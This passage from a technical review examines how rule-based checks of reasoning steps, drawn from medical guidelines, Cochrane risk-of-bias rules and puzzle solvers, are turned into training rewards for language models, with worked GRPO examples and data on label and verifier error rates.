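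The researchers also tested the models on guidelines kept out of training. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, wrote 100 cases and two altered versions of each, one that kept the recommended action the same and one that changed it. The tested models received the guideline passage with each case, so they had to apply a rule but didn't need to remember it.

| Result | Before training | Answers from text | Answers from code |
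|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, all 300 versions | 58.7% | 64.3% | 68.3% |
| Both actions right, action should stay the same | 47% | 52% | 59% |
| Both actions right, action should change | 35% | 41% | 51% |
| Right action with sound written reasons | 50–52% | 55–56% | 59–60% |

The advantage of code was largest for pairs in which the action should change, where practice with altered patients would be expected to help. The last row shows a range because two judge models graded the written reasons. MedGuideX gave the right action without adequate reasons in 8 to 9% of the versions, so training it on correct actions had not closed the gap between its answers and its reasoning.

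GPT-6.1 Sol wrote these cases and their reference actions, and also served as one of the judges. A medical expert reviewed 50 of its verdicts on written reasons and agreed with 47, but the reference actions had no such review. The results therefore measure agreement with GPT-6.1 Sol, which may misread the same parts of a guideline as the models it grades. In a separate comparison, two physicians usually preferred MedGuideX's reasoning to GPT-5.0's when they had a preference. This evidence is even weaker because the researchers had selected cases in which MedGuideX's explanations looked better.

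Shen and colleagues tried one process reward. For each answer, a program retrieved the most relevant recommendation, and GPT-5.4 mini judged whether the model's reasoning was consistent with it. They added this score to the reward for the right action and repeated the reinforcement learning from the same starting point. Average accuracy was 56.15% with the judge and 58.85% without it, and accuracy was lower with the judge on all four benchmarks.

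This result is evidence against that particular judge, but it is only weak evidence about rule-based process rewards, because the judge was learned and the retrieval step could give it the wrong recommendation. The functions already produced a path for every question, so a program could have compared the model's stated conditions with the executed ones, but the paper contains no such experiment.

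### Is the risk-of-bias rule the one Cochrane published?

Risk-of-bias assessment should be easier to encode than most medical guidelines because Cochrane's RoB 2 already has set questions, permitted answers and a mapping from answers to judgements. Pronesti and colleagues say the decision rules behind their coherence measure are those used in RoB 2. However, their rule for randomisation differs from Cochrane's when a sequence is non-random but concealed, and a full comparison shows further differences.

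In the detailed guidance from Cochrane (2019), the randomisation domain has three questions. Was the sequence of assignments random? Was it concealed until patients had been enrolled and assigned? Do baseline differences suggest a problem? Reviewers can answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and the "probably" answers count the same as the definite ones. Concealment matters most:

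- If the sequence was not concealed, the risk is high, whatever the other answers.
- If there is no information about concealment, the risk is high when baseline differences suggest a problem. Otherwise there are "some concerns".
- If the sequence was concealed, the risk is low unless the sequence was non-random or baseline differences suggest a problem. In either of those cases there are "some concerns".

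Even this procedure had to be assembled from more than one part of the guidance. The table that maps answers to judgements has no row for a non-random sequence that was concealed and produced no suspicious differences. The written criteria a page earlier cover that case, but a decision tree coded from the table alone would return no judgement for such a trial.

The next table applies both rules to eight kinds of trial. It treats "moderate" as "some concerns", and a *predictable* sequence as one that was not concealed.

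| Trial | Rule of Pronesti and colleagues | RoB 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, concealed, no suspicious differences | low | low |
| Random, concealed, suspicious differences | high | some concerns |
| Random, but recruiters could see the next assignment | moderate | high |
| Non-random, concealed, no suspicious differences | high | some concerns |
| Non-random, not concealed | high | high |
| Method not described, concealed, no suspicious differences | moderate | low |
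| Neither method nor concealment described, no suspicious differences | moderate | some concerns |
| Neither method nor concealment described, suspicious differences | moderate | high |

The two rules agree on three of the eight rows. Some of the disagreements would seldom arise. For example, it is usually impossible to conceal a non-random sequence. The disagreement in the third row is more serious. If a computer generates a random list and somebody pins it to a notice board in the clinic, doctors can steer patients as easily as they could in the 1948 trial. RoB 2 rates this as high risk, but the encoded rule rates it as moderate.

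The encoded rule also requires a model to label the sequence *predictable* or *unpredictable*, with no option for "no information", an answer that reviewers often need. Cochrane cites a review in which only 45% of trials in journals that endorse a common reporting standard adequately reported concealment, compared with 22% of trials elsewhere. Pronesti and colleagues allow "not reported" in a separate domain for concealment, but the randomisation rule does not use that label.

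That separate domain points to the likely cause of the mismatch. RoB 2 has five domains, and Higgins and colleagues instruct reviewers not to add any. Pronesti and colleagues have nine, lettered A to I. The first six are random sequence generation, allocation concealment, blinding of patients and staff, blinding of outcome assessment, incomplete outcome data and selective reporting. These match six of the seven domains in Cochrane's older tool, described in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017). The older tool's seventh domain was a catch-all for other biases.

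The remaining three domains cover whether the groups had similar outcomes at baseline, whether they had similar characteristics at baseline, and whether there was contamination, meaning that the comparison group also received the treatment. All three appear in *Suggested risk of bias criteria for EPOC reviews* (2017) by EPOC, the Cochrane group for reviews of how health care is organised. They account for only 183 of the 2,946 examples in the dataset Pronesti and colleagues built.

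The randomisation rule mixes old and new criteria in the same way. Its first two lines correspond to EPOC's criteria, which rate a non-random method as high risk and an unspecified one as "unclear". The line about baseline imbalance resembles a question in RoB 2's randomisation domain. The dataset's entry for the Crohn disease trial pairs the old tool's name for the domain, "random sequence generation (selection bias)", with RoB 2's definition, "bias arising from the randomization process".

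The label "moderate" may also have changed meaning. The older tool's middle rating was "unclear", which covered both a lack of information and uncertainty about whether a flaw mattered. Pronesti and colleagues mark "moderate" with a question mark, which suggests that it stands for "unclear". If so, a trial that doesn't report its methods gets a label that implies a medium-sized problem, even though nobody knows whether there is a problem.

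A high coherence score therefore shows agreement with this particular encoding rather than with RoB 2. If a model labels a trial *reported*, *random*, *predictable* and *none*, and concludes "high", it has followed Cochrane's published logic, but the coherence measure counts it as incoherent. The step labels can still be useful, and the human verdicts in the data may well follow the older criteria.

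### Why procedures resist encoding

Vague terms are the most obvious obstacle. For incomplete outcome data, Pronesti and colleagues label the amount missing *none*, *low* or *high*, but give no cut-off between low and high. Some researchers treat less than 5% as small and more than 20% as large, but Higgins and colleagues reject any such threshold. In their example, outcomes are missing for 10% of the 1,000 patients in a trial group. Of the 900 patients with data, 18 (2%) died. If 20 of the missing 100 also died, the true death rate is 3.8%, nearly double. Missing 10% of outcomes would matter much less if deaths were common.

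A programmer can deal with this by writing "high means more than 20%", which makes the check exact but replaces Cochrane's procedure with a different one. The alternative is to leave the label to a person or a model. This keeps the procedure intact, but the check is then only as reliable as the label. *Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent* gives further examples from the instructions in Cochrane reviews, such as missing data "balanced in numbers" across groups, where the instructions give no measure of balance. Cochrane suggests that review teams practise on results from about three trials and discuss how best to answer the questions. This means the written procedure is incomplete even for trained people until they agree on how to read it.

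Some procedures deliberately leave room for judgement. When a trial assigns participants by a sound, concealed method but has suspicious baseline differences, Cochrane's default rating is "some concerns", though reviewers may reasonably settle on low or high after investigating. They may also consider whether the investigators had strong beliefs about the treatment, since that gives them a motive to interfere with assignments. Code can reproduce the default, but a verifier that enforces it would penalise a model for departing from it with good reason.

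Exceptions are easier to encode but still easy to get wrong, as the urine rule shows. They also make testing harder. A rule with ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 possible inputs, and an error may affect only a few. Shen and colleagues tested their functions on sampled inputs, but even testing every input would only have compared the code with GPT-5.4's tree.

Guidelines may also disagree. Shen and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out other countries' guidelines, so their rules cannot check a doctor who follows one of them. Guidance from a single organisation can conflict too. If a randomised trial reports nothing about baseline characteristics, the Cochrane EPOC criteria rate it as high risk on that item, while RoB 2 can still rate the randomisation as low risk. A verifier can apply either rule, but readers need to know which one it used to interpret its verdict.

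Patients with several conditions raise a related difficulty, because each MedGuideX function encodes one recommendation and nothing in the pipeline combines them. Suppose one function recommends an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a patient's arthritis, and another recommends avoiding such drugs because of the patient's kidney disease. Both functions may be faithful to their guidelines, but a doctor needs to know which recommendation takes priority. Unless a guideline covers the combination, there is no text to encode that settles this, so the functions can cover most individual recommendations and still be inadequate for many actual patients.

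Finally, procedures change. Cochrane's move to RoB 2 reduced seven domains to five and replaced "unclear" with "some concerns", so renaming the rules and labels written for the old tool isn't enough to update them. Xu and colleagues describe the same problem in clinical prediction, where hospitals start recording new variables and drop old ones, and experts redefine diseases. Their system keeps each version of its rules and uses a language model to revise the latest one in small steps. When the variables changed in a simulation, starting from the old rules helped the system adapt.

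Correcting the code is enough for a program that runs the rules at decision time, but a model trained on the rules also needs new labels and another round of training. When Shen and colleagues moved the exception in the urine rule to its proper place, at least one reference answer changed in four of the rule's six counterfactual questions. In two of those four, the altered patient now got the same action as before the alteration, so the questions no longer met the dataset's criteria. The researchers did not retrain the model on corrected labels, and its published results still rest on the original ones.

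## How do the checks become a training reward?

A rule-based verifier gives a separate verdict on each step, but the usual training methods need a single number for the whole reasoning trace. Pronesti and colleagues get this number by addition. At each step *t*, their program checks whether the model named the step that the procedure requires at that point, and whether its label matches the reference label. Each check gives a score from 0 to 1, which the program multiplies by a preset weight:

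*r(t) = name weight × name score + label weight × label score*

The reward for a trace with *T* steps is the sum of these step rewards plus a reward for the final answer:

*R = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) + r(answer)*

If all the step weights are zero, only the last term remains, so an outcome reward is a special case of this formula. The paper doesn't give the weights, which determine how many wrong labels a right answer can offset. The name score is easy to earn because the prompt lists the steps in order and the model only has to copy them. The training curves also show a reward for the trace's layout, which the formula leaves out. This layout reward levelled off early, once the model had learned the layout.

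### How GRPO uses the reward

Pronesti and colleagues train mainly with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several traces written for the same question. In their experiments, the model writes 16 traces per group. Each trace then gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

*advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation*

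Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the trace more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.

For example, the 2015 Crohn disease trial has the reference labels *reported*, *random*, *unpredictable* and *none*, and a low risk of bias. Suppose each correct step name and each correct label adds 0.125 to the reward, so that four steps add up to 1, and the right answer adds another 1. These weights are illustrative. The model writes four traces, all with the right step names. Two mistakenly label the sequence *predictable*, which implies moderate risk under the decision rule.

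| Trace | Third label | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | *unpredictable* | low | 2 | 1.12 |
| Wrong label, right answer | *predictable* | low | 1.875 | 0.87 |
| Wrong label, wrong answer | *predictable* | moderate | 0.875 | −1.12 |
| Right labels, wrong answer | *unpredictable* | moderate | 1 | −0.87 |

The mean reward is 1.4375 and the standard deviation is about 0.504. For the fully correct trace, (2 − 1.4375) / 0.504 gives 1.12.

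The trace with a wrong label and the right answer contradicts itself, because it labels the sequence predictable and then concludes that the risk is low. Training still reinforces it almost as strongly as the correct trace. The trace that draws the proper conclusion from the same wrong label gets the lowest advantage of the four. Once a model has written *predictable*, it therefore gets a higher advantage by contradicting that label than by following the rule.

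This happens because the formula has no term for coherence, which Pronesti and colleagues measure only after training. Coherence can still improve indirectly, as it did in their experiments. If the reference labels imply the reference answer, a model that matches all of them will also be coherent.

The program could also reward coherence directly with a bonus. A bonus of 0.5 would still leave the self-contradicting trace with an advantage of 0.33. With a bonus of 1, the two traces with a wrong label would both score 1.875, slightly below the new group mean of 1.94, so training would mildly discourage both.

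Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school mathematics problems. They rewarded it for right answers, correct arithmetic in its steps, and consistency, meaning that it gave the final answer its reasoning had reached. The final answer matched the reasoning in 89% of cases, compared with 62% when the same starting model was trained with an outcome reward. Accuracy was 76% either way. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the consistency reward from that of the arithmetic checks.

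### What does the theorem guarantee?

Pronesti and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, correct traces have a positive advantage on average and incorrect traces a negative one. Let *p* be the probability that the model writes a correct trace, *C* the average reward of correct traces, *I* the average reward of incorrect traces, and *s* the standard deviation of all rewards. The overall average reward is *pC + (1 − p)I*. Subtracting it from *C* and from *I*, and dividing by *s*, gives the two average advantages:

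- Correct traces: *(1 − p)(C − I) / s*
- Incorrect traces: *−p(C − I) / s*

If the model writes both kinds of trace and *C* is greater than *I*, the first expression is positive and the second is negative.

The theorem assumes that *C* is greater than *I*, meaning that correct traces already earn more on average than incorrect ones. It also assumes that rewards vary and that groups are large enough for their means and standard deviations to be close to the true values. The result follows almost directly from these assumptions, because GRPO gives a positive advantage to any trace that scores above its group's average.

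Whether the main assumption is safe depends on what "correct" means. A trace that matches every reference label and the reference answer earns the maximum reward by definition. But if a correct trace is one that describes the trial accurately, the reference labels must also be accurate enough, and the proof cannot show that they are.

The theorem also covers outcome rewards as a special case, so it gives no reason to prefer process rewards. In the Crohn example, an outcome reward would give an advantage of 1 to both traces that end in "low" and −1 to the other two. The correct trace would then have a positive advantage, and the three flawed ones would average −0.33. Adding the step scores makes that average −0.37.

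The theorem concerns averages, so individual flawed traces can still have positive advantages. The self-contradicting trace has an advantage of 0.87, but the other two flawed traces bring the average below zero.

### How much do the weights matter?

In the example, the step scores change the advantages only slightly, because a wrong label lowers the reward by 0.125 and a wrong answer lowers it by 1. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so how much a label matters also depends on what else varies in the group. Suppose all four traces give the right answer and one has a wrong label. The rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 1.875, and the advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. The single wrong label is now penalized more strongly than a wrong answer was in the earlier example. If labels counted for a hundredth as much, the advantages would be almost the same, because the standard deviation would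 shrink by the same factor.

Process rewards can help here. An outcome reward would give all four traces the same score, so their advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. Such ties are common on hard questions. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) sampled answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters before training it. All of the model's answers were wrong for 46% of the problems in one mathematics dataset and 83% in a harder one. Step scores could still separate better attempts from worse ones on these problems.

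DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Pronesti and colleagues also tested, filters out questions for which the final answers are all right or all wrong. As they describe it, the filter ignores the step scores, so it would discard the questions for which only those scores distinguish one response from another.

The same effect can do harm when a step reward is a poor guide to success. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines agents that received a small extra reward for prediction at each step. It argues that normalisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, can cancel the small weight developers give such a reward. The agents' training collapsed, and they ended up behaving optimally for the prediction reward. A rule-based check with a mistaken reference label could also have too much influence whenever all the final answers agree.

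Adding rewards before normalising them also loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two traces and two pass-or-fail checks. If one trace passes neither check, the advantages are the same whether the other passes one or both. The paper's method normalises each reward separately before adding them.

In the Crohn example, the step rewards of 1, 0.875, 0.875 and 1 would become 1, −1, −1 and 1, and the answer rewards would become 1, 1, −1 and −1. The method then rescales their sums, 2, 0, −2 and 0, across the training batch. Training would no longer reinforce the self-contradicting trace, but one wrong label would count as much as a wrong answer. Developers can change this by weighting the normalised rewards, but Liu and colleagues found that weights do not always produce the intended priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than another. They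 report that the method outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding, although those experiments did not reward individual reasoning steps.

The weights can also change during training. Kim and colleagues keep a running average of the model's score on each kind of claim and give more weight to the kinds with the lowest averages. In chess, this reduced the error in win rate estimates by 15% compared with fixed weights when the model was first trained on a million example positions. With only 10,000 examples, the gains were modest. For risk-of-bias traces, the same method would soon shift weight from the step names, which the model can copy, to the labels it gets wrong most often.

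### Which step earned the reward?

The summed reward also does not solve credit assignment. The program identifies which label was wrong, but the sum discards this information. A trace with a wrong first label gets the same 1.875 as one with a wrong fourth label, if both give the right answer. GRPO then applies one advantage to the whole trace, so in the Crohn example, training makes the mistaken label *predictable* more likely in the trace with the right answer. It also makes four correct labels less likely in the trace with the wrong answer.

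These effects partly cancel out. The label *unpredictable* appears in traces with advantages of 1.12 and −0.87, which average 0.12, while the label *predictable* averages −0.12. Training therefore favours the correct label overall, but the push towards the answer "low", at 0.99, is eight times as strong. A model can learn the right label over many groups, but only from a weak signal mixed with the effects of everything else in the traces.

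*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether directing credit to the relevant part of the text helps. The models answered logic questions with "true", "false" or "unknown", and wrote a separate line of reasoning for each possibility. Lean, a formal proof checker, checked the reasoning for "true" and "false". Each line of reasoning received its own advantage, plus one shared by the whole response. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks.

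| Where the separate advantages went | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary GRPO) | 92.7% |
| To the matching line of reasoning | 93.7% |
| To the whole response | 90.8% |
| To random stretches of text | 86.9% |
| To the wrong line, with "true" and "false" swapped | 72.8% |

Applying detailed feedback to the whole response was worse than giving no detailed feedback. Directing it correctly gained only one percentage point, or roughly 16 of the 1,700 test questions. Ordinary GRPO's result is also hard to interpret, because training with random rewards raised the score from 90.0% to 91.9%. The experiment is better evidence that misdirected feedback does harm than that well-directed feedback helps much.

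If the final answer is wrong, *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) rewards the steps before the first error in the trace and penalises only what comes after it. It uses a learned judge to find the error, but a rule-based verifier could find it by comparing labels. In the Crohn example, the method would reward *reported* and *random* and start the penalty at *predictable*.

Agrawal and colleagues give each step its own advantage, based on the sum of its score and the scores of all later steps, so an early step gets credit for making good later steps possible. They use a learned judge to score the steps, but only when every final answer in a group is wrong.

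Adding up the scores from each step to the end of the trace favours early steps, even when the later ones are correct. If every step in a group of four-step traces scored 1, the sums would be 4, 3, 2 and 1. The method compares each sum with the average over all steps, so the last step would get a negative advantage. For a procedure with a fixed list of questions, a developer could avoid this by comparing each step only with the same step in other traces.

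### Comparing actions from the same state

Even then, the third steps may follow different earlier steps, so the model may not have faced quite the same decision each time. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, solve this by comparing actions that start from the same state. They train models on puzzles for which a solver can calculate the best next moves. A program then scores each action:

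- **+1** if it is one of the solver's preferred moves
- **0** if it is an acceptable move that the solver does not prefer
- **−1** if it is illegal or unreadable, or enters a wrong digit in Sudoku

The solver works differently for each puzzle. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, it searches for the shortest solutions, and any move that starts one of them scores +1. In Sudoku, it picks correct digits in cells with only one possible value or, if there are none, in the cells with the fewest possible values. A correct digit in any other cell scores 0.

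In Minesweeper, the solver uses the visible numbers to calculate each hidden cell's probability of containing a mine. The preferred moves are revealing a cell that is certainly safe and flagging a certain mine. If neither is possible, the preferred move is the least risky guess. The solver doesn't use the mines' actual locations, so a well-chosen guess scores +1 even if it hits a mine, and a reckless one scores 0 even on a safe cell.

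At each state, the model writes four responses, each with one move and, optionally, some reasoning. The program subtracts the average of the four rewards from each one. For rewards of +1, +1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.25 and the differences are 0.75, 0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. Training rescales these differences across the batch to get the advantages and leaves out any group whose four rewards are the same. The program plays one of the highest-scoring moves, and the model then writes four responses to the new position.

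The credit for a move therefore doesn't depend on how the game ends. But the program checks only the move, so training also reinforces unsound reasoning that happens to precede a good move.

Risk-of-bias assessment would allow a similar comparison. After writing *reported* and *random* for the Crohn trial, a model could write the third step four times. If it wrote *unpredictable* three times and *predictable* once, the wrong label, *predictable*, would get a negative advantage whatever answer followed. The model could then write several final answers to the same set of labels, and the decision rule could identify the coherent ones. Pronesti and colleagues compared only complete traces.

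Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, separately on each puzzle. They compared their method with GRPO using an outcome reward and with VinePPO, which estimates the value of a state by having the model continue from it several times. The table shows the share of puzzles solved in five test runs of 100 games each. The trained models had no help from the solver in these runs.

| Method | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
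|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| VinePPO | 6.8% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Solver-based step rewards | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| The solver itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

The gains are large, but the methods did not use the same amount of computing. The solver-based method and GRPO each generated 256 responses for the first move of every update, but Yuan and colleagues did not match the total over the rest of the games. They also tested each trained model repeatedly but did not repeat the training, so the results do not show how much performance would vary between training runs. Running the solvers added little time, about a second per update for Sokoban and a few thousandths of a second for the other puzzles.

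The solver helped both by scoring the moves and by steering the games towards better positions. In Sokoban, a simpler version without the groups of four responses per state solved 22.6% of puzzles. So scoring each move seems to account for most of the gain over GRPO, while comparing responses to the same state and steering the games added about six points combined.

The method also needs a reliable solver. When the researchers randomly swapped the scores of +1 and 0 for 20% of legal moves, the Sokoban result fell from 28.4% to 14.6%, close to GRPO's. Swapping 40% gave 16.8%, so more errors did not always lower the result. The researchers did not compare their method with training the model to copy the solver's moves, a simpler way to use the same information.

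The training carried over somewhat to other tasks. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a base version of the model on mathematics and all three puzzles. With solver-based rewards on the puzzles, it averaged 52.8% on seven general reasoning benchmarks, compared with 51.3% with outcome rewards and 49.3% after training on mathematics alone.

Customer service has no equivalent solver, so in an experiment on τ²-Bench, Yuan and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to propose three reference actions at each state. The model in training, Qwen3-8B, scored +1 if its action matched any of them, 0 for other valid actions and −1 for invalid ones. A program checked whether tool calls matched exactly, and a language model checked whether messages matched in meaning. DeepSeek had access to information hidden from Qwen, including the evaluation criteria and the reference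 solution. The researchers trained Qwen only on tasks that DeepSeek had solved in all four trial runs.

The next table gives the success rate per attempt on tasks kept out of training. The telecom tasks came from a domain that was absent from training.

| Method | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.1% | 41.5% | 20.2% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 34.8% | 43.4% | 13.5% |
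| Step rewards from DeepSeek | 46.4% | 55.3% | 22.5% |

The airline set had only 23 tasks, with three attempts at each, so the improvement over GRPO amounts to eight more successes in 69 attempts. In telecom, the success rate rose slightly compared with no training, but the share of tasks solved in all three attempts fell from 7.0% to 4.4%.

These results suggest that feedback on individual actions can help even when it comes from an imperfect source. But the feedback in this trial came from a learned judge with an answer key, and a sensible action scored 0 if DeepSeek had not proposed it.

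## How often is the check itself wrong?

A rule-based verifier always gives the same verdict on the same trace, but that verdict can be wrong. If the stored reference label for the 1948 anticoagulant trial were *random*, the program would penalise every trace with the correct answer, *non-random*, and running it again would not reveal the mistake. Apart from gaps in the encoded rules, the two main sources of error are wrong reference labels and failures to detect that a trace agrees with the label.

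### Labels written to fit a known answer

Llama 3.1 405B wrote the silver labels that Pronesti and colleagues used for training. Its prompt included the human reviewers' rating, so the model had to justify that rating rather than read the paper to find out what happened.

Showing the model the rating helps by discouraging labels that conflict with the reviewers' conclusion. Without the rating, the same model matched the reviewers on only 68% of the examples in one test set, and its labels implied its own final answer in 51%.

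However, different sets of labels can usually produce the same rating. Ten of the 16 label combinations for randomisation lead to "moderate", so a model can justify that rating with several false labels. Reviewers may also have followed a different rule from the encoded one. Suppose investigators pinned a random allocation list to a notice board, and reviewers rated the trial "high", as RoB 2 requires. The true labels are *reported*, *random*, *predictable* and *none*, which give "moderate" under the encoded rule, so the trace can reach "high" only if it includes a false label.

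Two master's students in natural language processing checked 20 of the traces against the papers. They judged every trace coherent and 96.7% of the labels correct. Each trace has three or four labels, so they found about two errors among 60 to 80 labels. If there were two errors in 60, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy is 88.5% to 99.6%. The next table shows how often all four labels in a trace would be correct if errors were independent.

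| Accuracy of each label | Traces with four correct labels |
|---|---|
| 88.5% | 61% |
| 96.7% | 87% |
| 99.6% | 98% |

Errors in one trace may not be independent, since a model that misreads how a trial assigned its patients may get two labels wrong. If so, more traces would be fully correct than if the same number of wrong labels occurred independently.

The interval also accounts only for sampling error. The students saw each label before judging it, which makes a plausible mistake easier to accept than if they had chosen the labels themselves. Their field was language processing, not clinical trials. The 20 traces were spread over nine domains of bias, or about two per domain, so the check could easily have missed a domain with poor labels.

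### Human reviewers also disagree

Experts could write the labels instead, but they often disagree about risk of bias. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

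In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently apply RoB 2 to 70 trials. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.16. The raters had medium to high expertise, but they did not practise together first. An early analysis of 30 of the trials, *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, reported agreement on the randomisation domain between 0.21 and 0.40.

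Shared instructions seem to help raters agree. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, studied four raters working on a review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five trials, kappa for the overall rating was −0.15. The team then wrote instructions on how to answer each question for that review. With the instructions, kappa was 0.11 for the first five trials and 0.42 for the remaining 11. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were so few trials and the last group contained different ones. Agreement can also be high within one team. Two reviewers in *The effectiveness of preoperative rehabilitation programmes on postoperative outcomes*, a review of knee surgery, reached a kappa of 0.73 with RoB 2.

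The older Cochrane tool is at least as relevant here, because six of the nine domains in Pronesti and colleagues' data match it. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compares the ratings different reviews gave the same physiotherapy trials, with up to 74 pairs of ratings per domain.

| Domain | Same rating | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 90.4% | 0.82 |
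| Random sequence generation | 85.1% | 0.69 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 70.2% | 0.53 |
| Selective reporting | 66.7% | 0.45 |
| Incomplete outcome data | 61.6% | 0.37 |

For the blinding of patients and staff, kappa was −0.04. Randomisation, the running example, is therefore one of the easier domains, and a label error rate measured there would be too low for the others.

These agreement rates give a rough estimate of how accurate reference labels are. Suppose one of the three possible ratings is correct for each trial, and reviewers err independently, choosing either wrong rating equally often. Each reviewer must then be right about 92% of the time for two reviewers to agree 85% of the time, and about 77% of the time for them to agree 62% of the time. These figures are for ratings of whole domains, and agreement on single steps could be higher or lower. Reviewers may also make the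 same mistake, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Much of the disagreement concerns the middle rating, "unclear". In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, outside reviewers reassessed 108 trials without seeing the original Cochrane ratings. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.02. The Cochrane reviewers had rated 66 trials as high risk and 33 as unclear, while the outside reviewers rated 31 as high and 74 as unclear. In 45 trials, the Cochrane reviewers chose "high" and the outside reviewers chose "unclear". A model trained on one group's ratings would learn a different boundary between "high" and "unclear" from a model trained on the other's.

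Some published ratings don't follow the stated tool. In *Adherence of systematic reviews to Cochrane RoB2 guidance was frequently poor*, Minozzi, Gonzalez-Lorenzo and colleagues (2022) examined 208 reviews that claimed to use RoB 2 and found that 12 had used the older tool. RoB 2 also requires a separate assessment for each outcome, because a trial may, for example, have complete data on deaths but not on pain. Of the 59 reviews with several main outcomes, 42 gave each trial only one assessment. A dataset that pairs one of these single ratings with a particular outcome may mislabel that outcome.

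### Other sources of labels

Expert labelling is slow but feasible. In the cannabis review, the raters needed 168.5 minutes per trial in the practice round and 41 minutes with the written instructions. Preparing the instructions and completing the practice round took about 40 hours. At 41 minutes each, one reviewer could assess 498 trials, the number of randomisation examples Pronesti and colleagues collected, in about 340 hours. Adding a second reviewer would double the time but also show which labels are contestable.

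A developer can instead start from the rules and generate cases to fit them, as Shen and colleagues did with medical guidelines. For risk of bias, a program could choose *non-random* and *predictable*, and a language model could write a trial report in which doctors assign patients by admission date. The label exists before the text, so nobody has to infer it. In Yuan and colleagues' puzzle experiments, solvers similarly compute the labels from the state of the game. Any mistake in the rules still carries over to the labels, and the language model may leave out the fact the label depends on. Invented reports are also probably clearer than real ones, where authors may mention concealment in half a sentence or not at all.

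Labels can also come from repeated sampling. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B solve each of a large set of machine-written mathematics and physics problems eight times. They kept an answer as the reference only if at least five solutions agreed. Llama could label trials the same way, without seeing the rating. Voting removes occasional slips, but if a model consistently mistakes assignment by surname for a random method, all eight attempts will agree on the wrong label.

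Checking labels against the source text can catch some errors from any of these methods. The labeller would have to support each label with an exact quotation, and a program would search the paper for it. If the labeller invented a quotation about a random number table, the program would not find it. But a real quotation may not support its label, and no quotation can prove *not reported*, because that label is a claim about the whole paper.

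### When the program rejects a correct answer

Even with a perfect reference, a verifier can be wrong about whether an answer matches it. A false rejection is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a false acceptance is a wrong answer that it accepts. The best measurements of these errors come from mathematics.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on answers from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It used GPT-4o to determine which answers actually matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 of these decisions across the datasets and mostly agreed with them (kappa = 0.93). The table shows the share of correct answers that each verifier rejected on two mathematics datasets and one general science dataset.

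| Verifier | MATH | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 12% | 53% |

VERL mostly compares strings of characters, while the other two can interpret formulas. They still reject many equivalent answers. In one example, the reference was π/4 and the model gave the same angle as 45°. The verifiers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms.

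False acceptances were rare. At least 98% of the answers each verifier accepted were correct. This figure is the verifier's precision, whereas the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. To calculate that rate from precision, we need to know what share of all the answers were right. If half the answers to the Skywork-OR1 problems were right, the Hugging Face verifier's precision of 98.8% would mean that it accepted about 1% of the wrong ones. If four in five were right, it would have accepted about 4% of the wrong ones.

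Aggarwal and colleagues found more errors of both kinds when answers were complex objects such as matrices and piecewise functions. For a test set called Principia VerifyBench, they collected cases where the rule-based program math-verify disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model, and asked people which was right. In the 168 cases where two annotators agreed, math-verify had rejected 70 of the 75 equivalent answers and accepted 88 of the 93 that were not equivalent.

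In the sampled disagreements between o3 and the fixed program, o3 was right 94% of the time. A fixed program can therefore accept wrong answers as well as reject right ones. These figures are not general error rates, because the researchers sampled only disagreements and drew equal numbers in each direction.

All these results concern final answers, and most of the false rejections would not occur with step labels. An angle can be written in many equivalent forms, but a model assessing randomisation must choose *random* or *non-random* from a list, so the program can compare labels without doing any algebra.

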